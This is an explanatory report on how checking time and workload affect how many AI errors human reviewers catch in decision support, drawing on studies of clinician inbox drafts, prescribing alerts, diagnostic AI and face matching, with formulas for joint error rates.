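# Evaluating AI decision support at the speed at which people will use it

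## What AI decision support is and why its accuracy alone does not settle how well it works

AI decision support is software that gives a person a recommendation, draft, score or alert and leaves the decision to them. A radiologist sees a mark the software has placed on a mammogram and decides whether to call the woman back. A doctor prescribing a drug sees a warning about an interaction and decides whether to go ahead. The organisation that buys such a system relies on the software to be right most of the time and on the person to notice when it is wrong.

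Developers mostly test the software alone, by running it on stored cases with known answers and counting the share it gets right. This share, called offline accuracy, is easy to measure and to compare between products. But a patient's care depends on what the doctor decides after seeing the AI's output, so the joint error rate matters more to the patient. This is the share of final decisions that are wrong after a person has acted on the AI's output. It can be lower than the AI's own error rate, because the person corrects some mistakes, or higher, because the person changes good outputs into bad ones. Much may depend on checking time, the time a person spends examining one output before accepting or changing it. The experimenter sets that time in a test, sometimes unintentionally, while the workload determines it in actual use.

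### The doctor's inbox

Many patients now write to their doctors through a portal, a secure website attached to the medical record. A language model can draft the reply, which the doctor then sends, edits or discards. More than 100 health systems use generative AI in clinicians' inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a simulation of this task in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-written drafts, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, Medical Economics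 reports. A third did not address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, according to the synopsis by epocrates, a medical reference service. The average doctor missed two thirds of the errors, so the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that the person notices and corrects) was about one third. Only one doctor corrected all four. For each faulty draft, 35 to 45% of the doctors sent it unedited. Subtracting them from the 13 to 15 who missed the error leaves between four and eight doctors per draft who edited the text but left the error in. A hospital that took edits as proof of checking would have counted these reviews as successful.

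The researchers chose the drafts so that 14 of the 18 were correct, which set the offline accuracy at 78%. If the doctors added no errors to the correct drafts, about 15% of the replies they sent still contained errors. Yet PcMED Project reports that in a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

The study gave all the doctors the same working conditions and did not vary time, so its results cannot show whether they would have caught more errors with ten minutes for each message, or fewer with a backlog. Biro and colleagues suggest that a run of good drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant, and they also discuss workload, but a study with one condition cannot separate these explanations. The study also lacked an unaided baseline, which is the error rate of the same people on comparable cases, in the same time, without the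 AI. Without that baseline, it cannot show whether doctors writing from scratch would also have missed the ketoacidosis.

Doctors in real clinics seem much less trusting. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots they have used few of the drafts and have nearly always had to edit them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) draws on audit logs for 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts they received. However, the usage rate does not show how many of the drafts they used were wrong, or how many of those they corrected.

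The live data give a first idea of pace. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply. If 20 seconds is 7%, a reply takes a little under five minutes, and checking the draft takes only part of that time. The average also doesn't show how much checking times vary. A doctor may spend three minutes on one draft at nine in the morning and a few seconds on each of the last ten in the evening. Working tempo is the term for this spread of checking times in real use, including its peaks and backlogs.

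### Overreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, whatever the cause. A doctor who does this may have been in a hurry, may not have known the right answer, or may not have checked the output.

One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for information. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when a doctor sends on the outdated vaccination guidance. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because no advice came, as when a doctor doesn't warn of a blood clot because the draft contains no warning.

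The idea grew out of research on aircraft cockpits, where crews came to depend on automated systems to monitor the flight and warn them of trouble. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) took the question into medicine in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They point out that most of the evidence still comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and mainly from aviation and industrial process control.

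Their 120 participants were medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student used a simulated computer system to prescribe for nine fictional patients, whose lists each included one medicine that was clearly dangerous for that patient. The system gave no alerts in a third of the scenarios, flagged the dangerous medicine in another third, and in the rest missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against a drug reference built into the system.

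| Share of scenarios in which students | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| prescribed the dangerous medicine (omission) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| withheld the safe medicine (commission) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Without decision support, the students caught about half of the dangerous prescriptions. With a system that missed the danger, they caught fewer than a quarter, even though they could have found it using what was on the screen. The faulty support led the students to check less than they would have on their own.

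Haste and distraction may not explain all of this. Lyell and colleagues interrupted the students with a calculation task in some scenarios and made other scenarios much longer, and neither change had a measurable effect on automation bias. They also cite earlier experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. Time spent looking at a case therefore doesn't reliably show that anyone has checked it. However, an interruption is different from a time limit, and the participants were students in a simulation, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a shorter checking time would have.

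### The AI alone, the pair at leisure, the pair at work

A test of decision support can measure the AI alone, a person using the AI with ample time, or a person using it at the speed of real work. Reports often don't distinguish between these, and a result from one is a poor predictor of the others.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a prominent study in *Science* of an AI working alone. The system, MAI-DxO (the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), uses a language model to play a panel of doctors who decide together what to ask, which tests to order and what the diagnosis is. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the work, describes the simulation, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI under test starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions,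 order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the published case lacks a requested result, that model makes up a plausible one. A third model grades the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a score of four or more counts as correct.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians who could not. On a set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

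On hard cases presented in this way, the system on its own finds the correct diagnosis more than twice as often as a generalist working alone, which gives a hospital good reason to try it. But none of the figures is for a doctor who uses the system, so the hospital cannot tell how often its own staff would accept wrong diagnoses or overrule right ones, or how either rate would change on a busy night shift. The comparison also left out specialist teams, who would normally handle such cases, and the simulation did not measure treatment or patients' health. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians reach independently. The study will use real patients instead of simulated cases but, as described, will still measure the AI alone.

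An AI can perform much better alone than it does with a user. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence on physicians who use AI for diagnosis and finds one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. In that trial, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better one does not remove the problem, because most of GPT-4's advantage was lost in how doctors used it.

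Those physicians worked on written cases, without a queue of patients waiting. Only a test at working speed measures the joint error rate that a service will have. It is also the hardest of the three tests to run, because evaluators have to find out how fast people work and then reproduce that pace.

### Whether hurried checking does harm

The main worry about working at speed is that hurried checking can remove the protection that review is assumed to give. A reviewer protects patients only by catching errors, which usually means opening the record, looking something up or thinking the case through afresh. With only a few seconds per case, the reviewer may do none of these. The joint error rate then rises towards the AI's own, while the organisation still believes it has two safeguards. It may even have accepted a less accurate AI than it would have allowed to act alone, because a doctor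 reads everything. Doctors in Biro and colleagues' study let two thirds of the errors through, which shows how little protection review can give. Separate experiments are needed to test whether more time would have helped them catch more.

Less checking may do no harm, and may even help, when the AI is more accurate than the person. Reviewers sometimes change correct outputs into wrong decisions, and the share of correct outputs they change this way is the false override rate. A doctor who is right in 47% of emergency cases and overrules a system that is right in 80% will often make things worse unless she can tell when the system is wrong. In the GPT-4 trial, the average physician would have scored higher by copying the model's answers. Thinking more slowly does not reliably prevent errors either. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biased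 thinking does, and extra time does little for a doctor who lacks the knowledge to recognise the mistake.

The prescribing experiment also gives this side some support, despite the automation bias it found. Counting both kinds of error, the students made about 57 errors per 100 scenarios without alerts, 14 with correct alerts and 142 with incorrect ones. At those rates, the alerts could have been wrong in about a third of scenarios before the students would have done better without them. This estimate favors the alerts because every scenario contained a dangerous prescription. On an ordinary ward most prescriptions are fine, so false alarms would weigh more.

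Screening offers the best evidence that radiologists can safely do less of the reading. In a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported mammography with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, the reading workload fell by 44% while cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. But the workload fell mainly because fewer radiologists read each low-risk image, and the trial did not test what happens when a radiologist has less time for each image.

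Both positions can be right for different tasks. The answer depends largely on whether the reviewer, in the seconds available, corrects more errors than she introduces, and on how serious those errors are. In an accuracy score, a misspelt medicine and a missed ketoacidosis each count as one wrong draft. Offline accuracy also doesn't include the catch rate or the false override rate, and a test with ample time measures both at a slower pace than the service may ever allow.

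## How to calculate the joint error rate from checking time

Many decisions made with AI support have only two possible answers, such as whether to call a woman back after a mammogram or pay a claim. For these decisions, the joint error rate depends on three quantities. The AI gets a share p of the cases wrong. A person who spends t seconds on each case changes a share d(t) of the wrong outputs (the catch rate) and a share f(t) of the correct outputs (the false override rate).

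With two possible answers, changing a wrong output always makes it right, and changing a correct one always makes it wrong. So a final decision is wrong if the AI erred and the person let the error stand, which happens in p(1 − d(t)) of cases, or if the AI was right and the person overruled it, which happens in (1 − p)f(t) of cases. The sum is the joint error rate:

E(t) = p(1 − d(t)) + (1 − p)f(t)

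The AI's error rate p has no t, because the output stays the same however long the person looks at it.

The formula can be checked against published results. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), the AI was right in 66.7% of cases. Participants overrode 35.1% of its wrong recommendations and adopted 81.6% of its correct ones, so they overrode 18.4% of the correct ones. The formula gives a joint error rate of 33.9%, which matches the measured accuracy of 66.1%. This match is expected because the formula only adds up the two ways of being wrong, and it is harder to find the values of d(t) and f(t).

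In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) assume that a person forms her own answer and keeps it whenever the AI agrees. She then catches an AI error only if her own answer is right and she sticks to it when the AI disagrees. She makes a false override if her answer is wrong and she keeps it when the AI gives the correct one. Their ten datasets contain over 41,000 decisions on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos, and the AI was wrong in 23% of cases. People kept their own answer 80% of the time when they disagreed with a wrong AI, but switched only 34% of the time when they disagreed with a correct one. Combined with how often each kind of disagreement arose, these averages imply a catch rate of about 45%, a false override rate of about 18% and a joint error rate of about 26%, slightly worse than the AI alone. The datasets differ a lot, though, and in some of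 them people with advice did better than the AI alone.

Doses, diagnoses and drafted letters have more than two possible answers, so a reviewer can notice that a dose is wrong and type in another wrong dose. Let w be the share of noticed errors that the reviewer replaces with a new error. The formula then needs another term:

E(t) = p(1 − d(t)) + p·d(t)·w + (1 − p)f(t)

Here d(t) counts every wrong output that the reviewer noticed and changed, even if her new answer was also wrong. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and the reviewer notices 90% of those errors but replaces a tenth of the ones she notices with another wrong answer, the extra term adds 0.45 percentage points to the joint error rate. An organisation that counts an error as caught only when the final decision is right can keep the shorter formula.

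*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment checks in the main US food-assistance programme, also allows for checks that fail. An ordinary check succeeds half the time in the main runs and 80% or 90% of the time in others. The simulation varies the time spent on each AI flag from 2.5 to 10 minutes. In those runs reviewers correct the same errors at every speed, so the only effect of faster checking is to save money. That convenient assumption can lead an organisation to buy the wrong system.

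### An invented example with two AI models

Suppose a service has to choose between two AI models (all numbers here are invented). Model A is wrong in 8% of cases, but its errors are obvious, such as a dose ten times too large. Model B is wrong in 5% of cases, but its errors are plausible, so a reviewer has to open the record to find them. With either model, reviewers overturn 1% of the correct outputs.

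| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 8% | 5% |
| Catch rate at 60 seconds | 90% | 90% |
| Catch rate at 10 seconds | 60% | 10% |
| Joint error rate at 60 seconds | 1.72% | 1.45% |
| Joint error rate at 10 seconds | 4.12% | 5.45% |

Model B is the better choice if reviewers have a minute for each case, but Model A is better if they have ten seconds. A buyer who compared the models' offline accuracy, or tested them with ample review time, would choose Model B. At ten seconds, Model B would be better only if reviewers caught more than about 37% of its errors.

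The example assumes a false override rate of 1% at both speeds, which may be wrong. Hurried reviewers might overturn fewer correct outputs because they have no time to think of objections, or they might overturn more because they misread the outputs. If the false override rate at ten seconds were zero, the joint error rates would be 3.2% for Model A and 4.5% for Model B, so the ranking would not change.

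At 60 seconds, reviewers introduce more than half of the remaining errors by overriding correct outputs. With Model B, missed errors account for 0.5 percentage points of the joint error rate and false overrides for 0.95. Training reviewers to catch the last tenth of the AI's errors would lower the joint error rate less than training them to leave correct outputs alone.

### When review beats the AI alone

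Review improves on the AI only if E(t) is lower than p. Rearranging the formula gives the condition

p·d(t) > (1 − p)·f(t)

The inequality holds when reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Dividing both sides by p·f(t) shows that the ratio of the catch rate to the false override rate must exceed (1 − p)/p. An AI with a 5% error rate produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. At a 1% error rate, they must be more than 99 times as likely. Model B's ratio at ten seconds is only 10, so the joint error rate of 5.45% is higher than the AI's own 5%. Model A's ratio at that speed is 60, well above the 11.5 required at its error rate.

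Real reviewers often fall short of the required ratio. In the 2022 experiment the ratio was about 1.9, but the AI's error rate required 2.0, and people with the AI did very slightly worse than the AI alone. The gap was much larger in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), where participants trying to tell lies from truth were right 76% of the time with a model that was right 90% of the time. To do that badly, they must have overturned about 16% of the model's correct judgments if they caught none of its errors, and about 27% if they caught all of them. False overrides also did damage in a face-matching experiment, which the next section describes.

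The condition becomes much harder to meet as the AI grows more accurate. When the AI errs in 1% of cases, a reviewer who catches every error still makes the results worse if she overturns slightly more than 1% of the correct outputs. If the catch rate d and the false override rate f stay fixed, review stops reducing errors once the AI's error rate falls to f/(d + f). With a catch rate of 90% and a false override rate of 1%, that point is about 1.1%. Below it, the service would make fewer errors with no review, an option discussed in a later section.

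The catch rate may also fall as errors become rarer. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that as AI improves, an organisation must pay reviewers more and more to keep them vigilant, because they spend nearly all their effort checking correct outputs. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. If reviewers aren't paid enough, they may become less vigilant without the organisation noticing.

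In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reaches a related result for a reviewer who knows the AI's error rate and decides how long to check so as to minimise total time, including the time needed to put right errors she misses. When the AI improves, she checks for less time, and the share of all outputs that still contain an error after her review stays the same. That share falls only once errors are so rare that checking takes more time than it saves. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to put right when missed, the threshold is an error rate of about 0.85%. Lijo leaves out false overrides, which would raise this threshold. He also assumes that the reviewer sets her own pace, whereas in a busy service the queue largely determines it.

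Reviewing can be worth continuing beyond the point where the error counts balance, because that condition gives every error equal weight and a missed ketoacidosis matters far more than an unnecessary blood test. If a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a false override, the required ratio at a 1% error rate falls from 99 to about 5. An organisation using this argument should set the weights before it sees the results, because choosing them afterwards can justify almost any review.

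### Why the catch rate rises with time and then levels off

A reviewer can raise her ratio by becoming more cautious. If she changes an output only when she is certain, she makes very few false overrides but also catches fewer errors. Comparing reviewers therefore requires measuring how well they tell wrong outputs from correct ones, separately from how willing they are to change an output.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology that deals with decisions on uncertain evidence, has such a measure. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI. The measure is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". The symbol looks confusingly like the catch rate d, from which one calculates it:

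d′ = z(d) − z(f)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.01) is −2.33. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 is as likely to change a correct output as a wrong one. In the invented example, d′ is 3.6 for both models at 60 seconds. At ten seconds it is 2.6 for Model A and 1.0 for Model B. Real values can be lower. When people in Berger and colleagues' datasets disagreed with the AI, they took its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.4.

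A reviewer's sensitivity (d′) limits how far she can reduce errors by adjusting her level of caution. Under the usual assumption of two normal curves of equal width, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 and the best possible level of caution can reduce an AI error rate of 5% to about 4%. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, she can reduce the rate only to 0.95%. To do so, she must overturn no more than about one correct output in 2,000, and at that level of caution she catches only a tenth of the errors.

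Psychologists have measured how sensitivity grows with time, mostly in simple laboratory tasks. In a common method, which *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* describes, participants see something and must wait for a tone before they answer. By moving the tone, the experimenter finds out how accurate people are after each length of time. The results usually fit a curve that goes back to the psychologist Wickelgren:

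d′(t) = L(1 − exp(−b(t − t0))) for t greater than t0, and 0 before that

In this equation, t is the time available and exp is the exponential function. Until t0, people do no better than chance. After that, sensitivity rises steeply at first, then more slowly towards a limit L. The rate b determines how fast sensitivity approaches L. As *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* explains, sensitivity reaches about 63% of L at time t0 + 1/b.

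The leading explanation is evidence accumulation. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the idea to wartime statistics, where Abraham Wald and Alan Turing worked out how to test a hypothesis by taking one sample at a time and stopping once the evidence was strong enough. People seem to decide in a similar way, gathering small, noisy pieces of evidence for each answer until the total for one of them reaches a threshold. A high threshold gives the noise time to average out. Under time pressure, people lower the threshold, so a short run of misleading evidence can settle the decision.

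Unlike the rise, the limit L for a reviewer depends on what she knows and what the record contains. A doctor who has never heard of the new vaccination guidance will pass the outdated advice whether she spends ten seconds or ten minutes checking it, unless she looks up the guidance.

The speed at which accuracy rises and the limit it reaches can also vary separately. In an experiment by Heitz and Engle, people with high and low working memory had to name the middle letter in a row of distracting letters, with deadlines between 200 and 700 milliseconds. On the hard rows, both groups began at chance and ended at about the same accuracy, but the group with high working memory got there sooner. A test with ample time would have found no difference between the groups. By the same reasoning, such a test can make two AI models look equally easy to check when checking one takes far longer.

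Decisions in these experiments take less than a second, while checking an AI output takes seconds or minutes and involves reading, scrolling and looking things up. Evidence then arrives in bursts, for example when the reviewer opens the medication list, so the curve may not keep its exact shape at that scale. Still, other lines of reasoning lead to a similar curve. Lijo takes his from the theory of searching for objects, in which the chance of still not having found something decays exponentially. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, also assume exponential decay, but only down to a floor of errors that no amount of review removes.

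Lijo tested his curve on AI reviewers that checked financial briefs with one planted error each. They caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A curve that levels off fitted these results slightly better than a straight line. But the tasks allowed only nine possible lookups, and the results are not direct evidence about people.

With L = 3.7, b = 0.066 per second and t0 = 5 seconds, the curve for Model B passes through the catch rates already assumed for 10 and 60 seconds. These values are invented, like the rest of the example.

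| Checking time | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s | 60 s | 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 10% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 91% |
| Joint error rate | 5.45% | 3.45% | 2.20% | 1.45% | 1.40% |

Increasing checking time from 10 to 20 seconds lowers the joint error rate by two percentage points, but increasing it from one minute to two makes almost no difference. The joint error rate falls below that of the AI alone at about 12 or 13 seconds. A service that allows ten seconds per check would gain a lot from a few more, and one that allows 60 could probably use some of its reviewers' time elsewhere.

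Using the average checking time can give the wrong joint error rate because the curve bends. Suppose reviewers spend ten seconds on half the cases and 60 seconds on the other half. The average is 35 seconds, for which the curve gives a joint error rate of 1.9%. The real rate is 3.45%, the average of 5.45% at ten seconds and 1.45% at 60 seconds. The calculation therefore has to use E(t) for each checking time, weighted by how often that time occurs.

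### How the workload sets the checking time

When reviewers must finish every case the same day, the average checking time per case is at most their total hours divided by the number of cases. Eighteen hours of reviewing a day is 64,800 seconds, which allows 60 seconds per case for 1,080 cases or 10 seconds per case for 6,480. Breaks, phone calls and slow screens reduce this time further.

When the caseload grows sixfold, from 1,080 to 6,480 cases a day, the number of wrong decisions the service makes with Model B grows more than twentyfold, from about 16 a day to about 353. Without review, Model B would make 324 errors on the larger caseload, so the 18 hours of review add 29. Even a perfect AI would not bring the number back to 16, because reviewers who overturn 1% of correct outputs would cause 65 errors.

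At 1,080 cases a day, the reviewers catch about 49 of the AI's errors and miss five. At 6,480, they catch 32 and miss 292. If the service records only the errors its reviewers catch, the AI will appear to make fewer mistakes than before, and managers might not notice the increase in missed errors.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes this trap in institutions that review AI-written submissions, such as patent offices and courts. It writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs to review in a period, L is the reviewer time needed to check each one properly, and C is the reviewer time available. (This L is unrelated to the limit of the speed-accuracy curve.) If 6,480 cases need 60 seconds each, V × L is 108 hours, six times the reviewer time the service has. Reviewers must then skip cases or check them less thoroughly, which lowers the catch rate, d. Missed errors,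 Vp(1 − d), grow with volume, while the institution learns only from the Vpd errors that its reviewers catch.

The constraint is a hypothesis that Naito has not calibrated on real institutions, but he cites evidence from patent offices that is consistent with it. Promoted examiners get fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid.

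Hiring may not solve the problem for long. If the load grows by 30% a year and nothing else adds capacity, doubling the number of reviewers offsets only 2.6 years of growth. Naito adds that a more accurate AI can make the problem worse if it leads people to submit more. He also notes that some work, such as acting on accepted outputs, grows with the number of those outputs, however accurate they are. His argument applies where anyone can submit as much as they like. He excludes diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, where the hospital controls the caseload and may be able to keep up.

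Missed errors can also take up reviewers' time. Bartolucci and Vivo study a team that later has to handle the complaints and repairs caused by errors it missed in review. In one of their calculations, a task takes an hour by hand and an average of 51 minutes with AI, made up of half an hour of review and, in 15% of cases, a long repair. Tasks still wait longer in the queue with AI unless the team working by hand would be busy more than about 76% of the time, because an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. In a service with daily deadlines, repairs would leave less time to check new cases, and hurried checking would lead to more repairs.

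They also show that a sensible reviewer responds to a long queue by checking less. She glances at each draft, estimates the risk that it contains an error, and examines only the drafts above a certain risk. Every minute she spends on one draft delays all the others, so she raises this threshold as the queue grows. In one calculation, the threshold rises from 11% to 33% when risky drafts become more common, so she approves drafts with up to a one-in-three chance of error without examining them. She checks less because of the queue, not because she is lazy or biased, and telling her to be more careful would not shorten it.

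### Assumptions that can fail

The formula for yes/no decisions is arithmetic, so it holds whatever the reviewers do. But predictions of d(t) and f(t) can be wrong for a service that nobody has measured.

People's accuracy without the AI is a poor estimate of the catch rate when the person and the AI find the same cases hard. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people's own answers were right in about 73% of the cases that the AI got right, but in only about 57% of those it got wrong. Berger and colleagues also simulated bringing in a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, whenever the first person and the AI disagreed. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. More checking time does little to reduce such shared errors unless the reviewer uses it to find new information.

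The catch rate is also an average over different kinds of error. A service could catch every misspelt medicine and no missed emergencies and still have a catch rate of 70%. That rate would change with the mix of cases even if the reviewers worked the same way. Estimating p and d separately for each serious type of error avoids these problems but requires many more test cases.

Fatigue also weakens the link between checking time and catch rate. A reviewer may catch more errors in ten seconds per case at the start of a shift than in ten seconds per case at the end, after several thousand cases. The formula uses the same catch rate for both unless the evaluator measures them separately.

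With experience, some reviewers learn where the AI tends to go wrong and catch more of its errors in the same time, while others learn that it is nearly always right and stop looking. Lijo produced the second effect in his AI reviewers by telling them that the error rate was 3% when it was 30%. They then looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs. Warning them that the stated rate was unverified hardly helped, but when he told them the true rate, they missed nothing. If people react similarly, a model's reputation alone can lower the catch rate, and a supplier who cuts the error rate from 8% to 5% may change d(t) as well as p. The service then has to measure the catch rate again to calculate the new joint error rate.

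## What experiments that vary decision time have found

To predict the joint error rate at working speed, an evaluator has to know how the catch rate and the false override rate change when people have less time. Researchers have studied this by asking people to make the same kind of decision with an automated aid, sometimes in a few seconds and sometimes with more time. Many of these experiments report reliance, which is how far people follow the aid, whether it is right or wrong. People who rely on an aid more accept more of its errors but also overturn fewer of its correct outputs, so a rise in reliance doesn't show that decisions got worse.

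A person who accepted all of the AI's recommendations would have the AI's error rate, p. If haste only turned a random share of people's overrides into acceptances, the joint error rate would move towards p, falling for people who had been doing worse than the AI and rising for those who had been doing better. But haste also weakens people's judgement, so a larger share of the overrides they still make are mistaken. The balance between these effects varies by task, which is one reason the experiments disagree.

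### Haste and reliance on a good aid

Some of the earliest experiments found that time pressure can improve performance. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, and varied both the time available and the aid's reliability. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

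Rice and Keller reported a similar experiment in the same year. According to Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid's recommendations and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure they tended to comply, and did as well as the aid or better. Compliance can explain why they matched the aid, but to do better, they must have rejected its errors more often than chance would allow, even in a hurry.

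Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when the targets were easy. That makes sense, because people who can plainly see a target have little reason to overrule a correct aid, so complying more often prevents few mistakes of this kind.

People who get used to complying with an aid under time pressure can also keep complying when they have more time. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students at New Mexico State University did a target-detection task in two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had worked under time pressure in the first session kept complying in the second, even when they had more time to overrule the aid, and performed just as well. The habit was useful with such an accurate aid, but it could hide the decline if a service's AI later got worse.

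Reliance can also mean asking an aid for help. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied people planning simulated military strikes and tightened the time requirements towards the end of the mission. People then used the automation significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. Because the pressure came late in the mission, practice or tiredness may explain some of the increase. How often people used the automation also doesn't show whether they used it well.

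Other researchers have found no rise in reliance. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices five or ten seconds to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. The participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second and then had to uncover it piece by piece with the mouse, which let the researchers measure how much they searched. In half of the trials, an aid indicated in advance whether the bag contained a threat. It was right 85% of the time, and nearly all its errors were false alarms.

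Participants given ten seconds were right in 90.4% of cases, and those given five seconds in 83.7%. The shorter limit did not make them depend on the aid more. Rieger and colleagues point out that the earlier studies had used much stronger time pressure, which may have left people no choice but to depend on the aid. Their own aid was also not very good compared with the participants, who were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it, so it was sensible to pay it little attention.

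That explanation holds better at ten seconds than at five. Rieger and colleagues also calculated sensitivity, using a measure closely related to d′. The aid scored 2.59, while participants scored 2.81 with ten seconds and 1.96 with five, averaged over trials with and without the aid. The aid was therefore slightly worse than people with ten seconds and clearly better than people with five. Those with five seconds might have done better by following it more. An organisation that compares an AI with its staff has to give the staff only as much time as they have at work, or it may reject an AI that would have helped them on a busy day.

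An aid that is clearly better than the person can offset the effects of time pressure. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search for target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure lowered people's sensitivity when they worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They also searched less of the image under time pressure and when they had the aid, which suggests that they followed the aid without checking thoroughly. But people with the aid still did worse than the aid alone at both speeds, so they must have overruled it too often or at the wrong moments.

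### Reliance and the acceptance of wrong advice

Greater reliance on an aid can do harm only when the aid's advice is wrong. To find out what happens in those cases, experimenters have to analyze them separately.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment that varied viewing time in a task that passport officers and bank staff perform. Online, 129 people in the United States looked at 78 pairs of faces and decided whether each pair showed the same person. The faces stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. After the faces disappeared, participants gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and gave a final answer, with no time limit on either answer. Participants knew that the system was right in 92.3% of cases.

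The table shows the results. The accuracy of the first answers follows from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.

| Time the faces were visible | 2 s | 5 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answers that were right | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Answers changed after the advice | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |

People changed their answers more often after a short look, and the advice improved their accuracy more. This is the greater reliance that the paper's title refers to. But part of the increase is automatic, because people who make more mistakes on their own disagree more often with a system that is nearly always right, and so have more occasions to change their minds.

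Cutting the viewing time from ten seconds to two raised the joint error rate from 20.2% to 22.4%. The system alone would have had an error rate of 7.7%, so letting people overrule it added 12.5 percentage points at ten seconds and 14.7 at two. Judging by the counts of changed answers, participants overturned about 17% of the system's correct verdicts and corrected only about a quarter of its wrong ones. Because the system was right about 12 times as often as it was wrong, their review would have reduced errors only if they had been more than 12 times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a correct one, and they were less than twice as likely.

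Participants were poor at judging when to switch to the system's answer. When their first answer differed from the system's, they switched about half the time if the system was right and about 40% of the time if it was wrong. More viewing time would be worthwhile only if it made them considerably better at telling these cases apart. Ten seconds may already have been plenty, since Hua and colleagues note that people usually answer such questions in five or six seconds when nobody hurries them.

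Hua and colleagues expected people in a hurry to accept more of the system's errors. On the pairs the system got wrong, its advice lowered participants' accuracy by 44% at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten, relative to their first answers. The difference between the speeds was not statistically significant. But each participant saw only two system errors at each speed, and Hua and colleagues say a study with more errors is needed.

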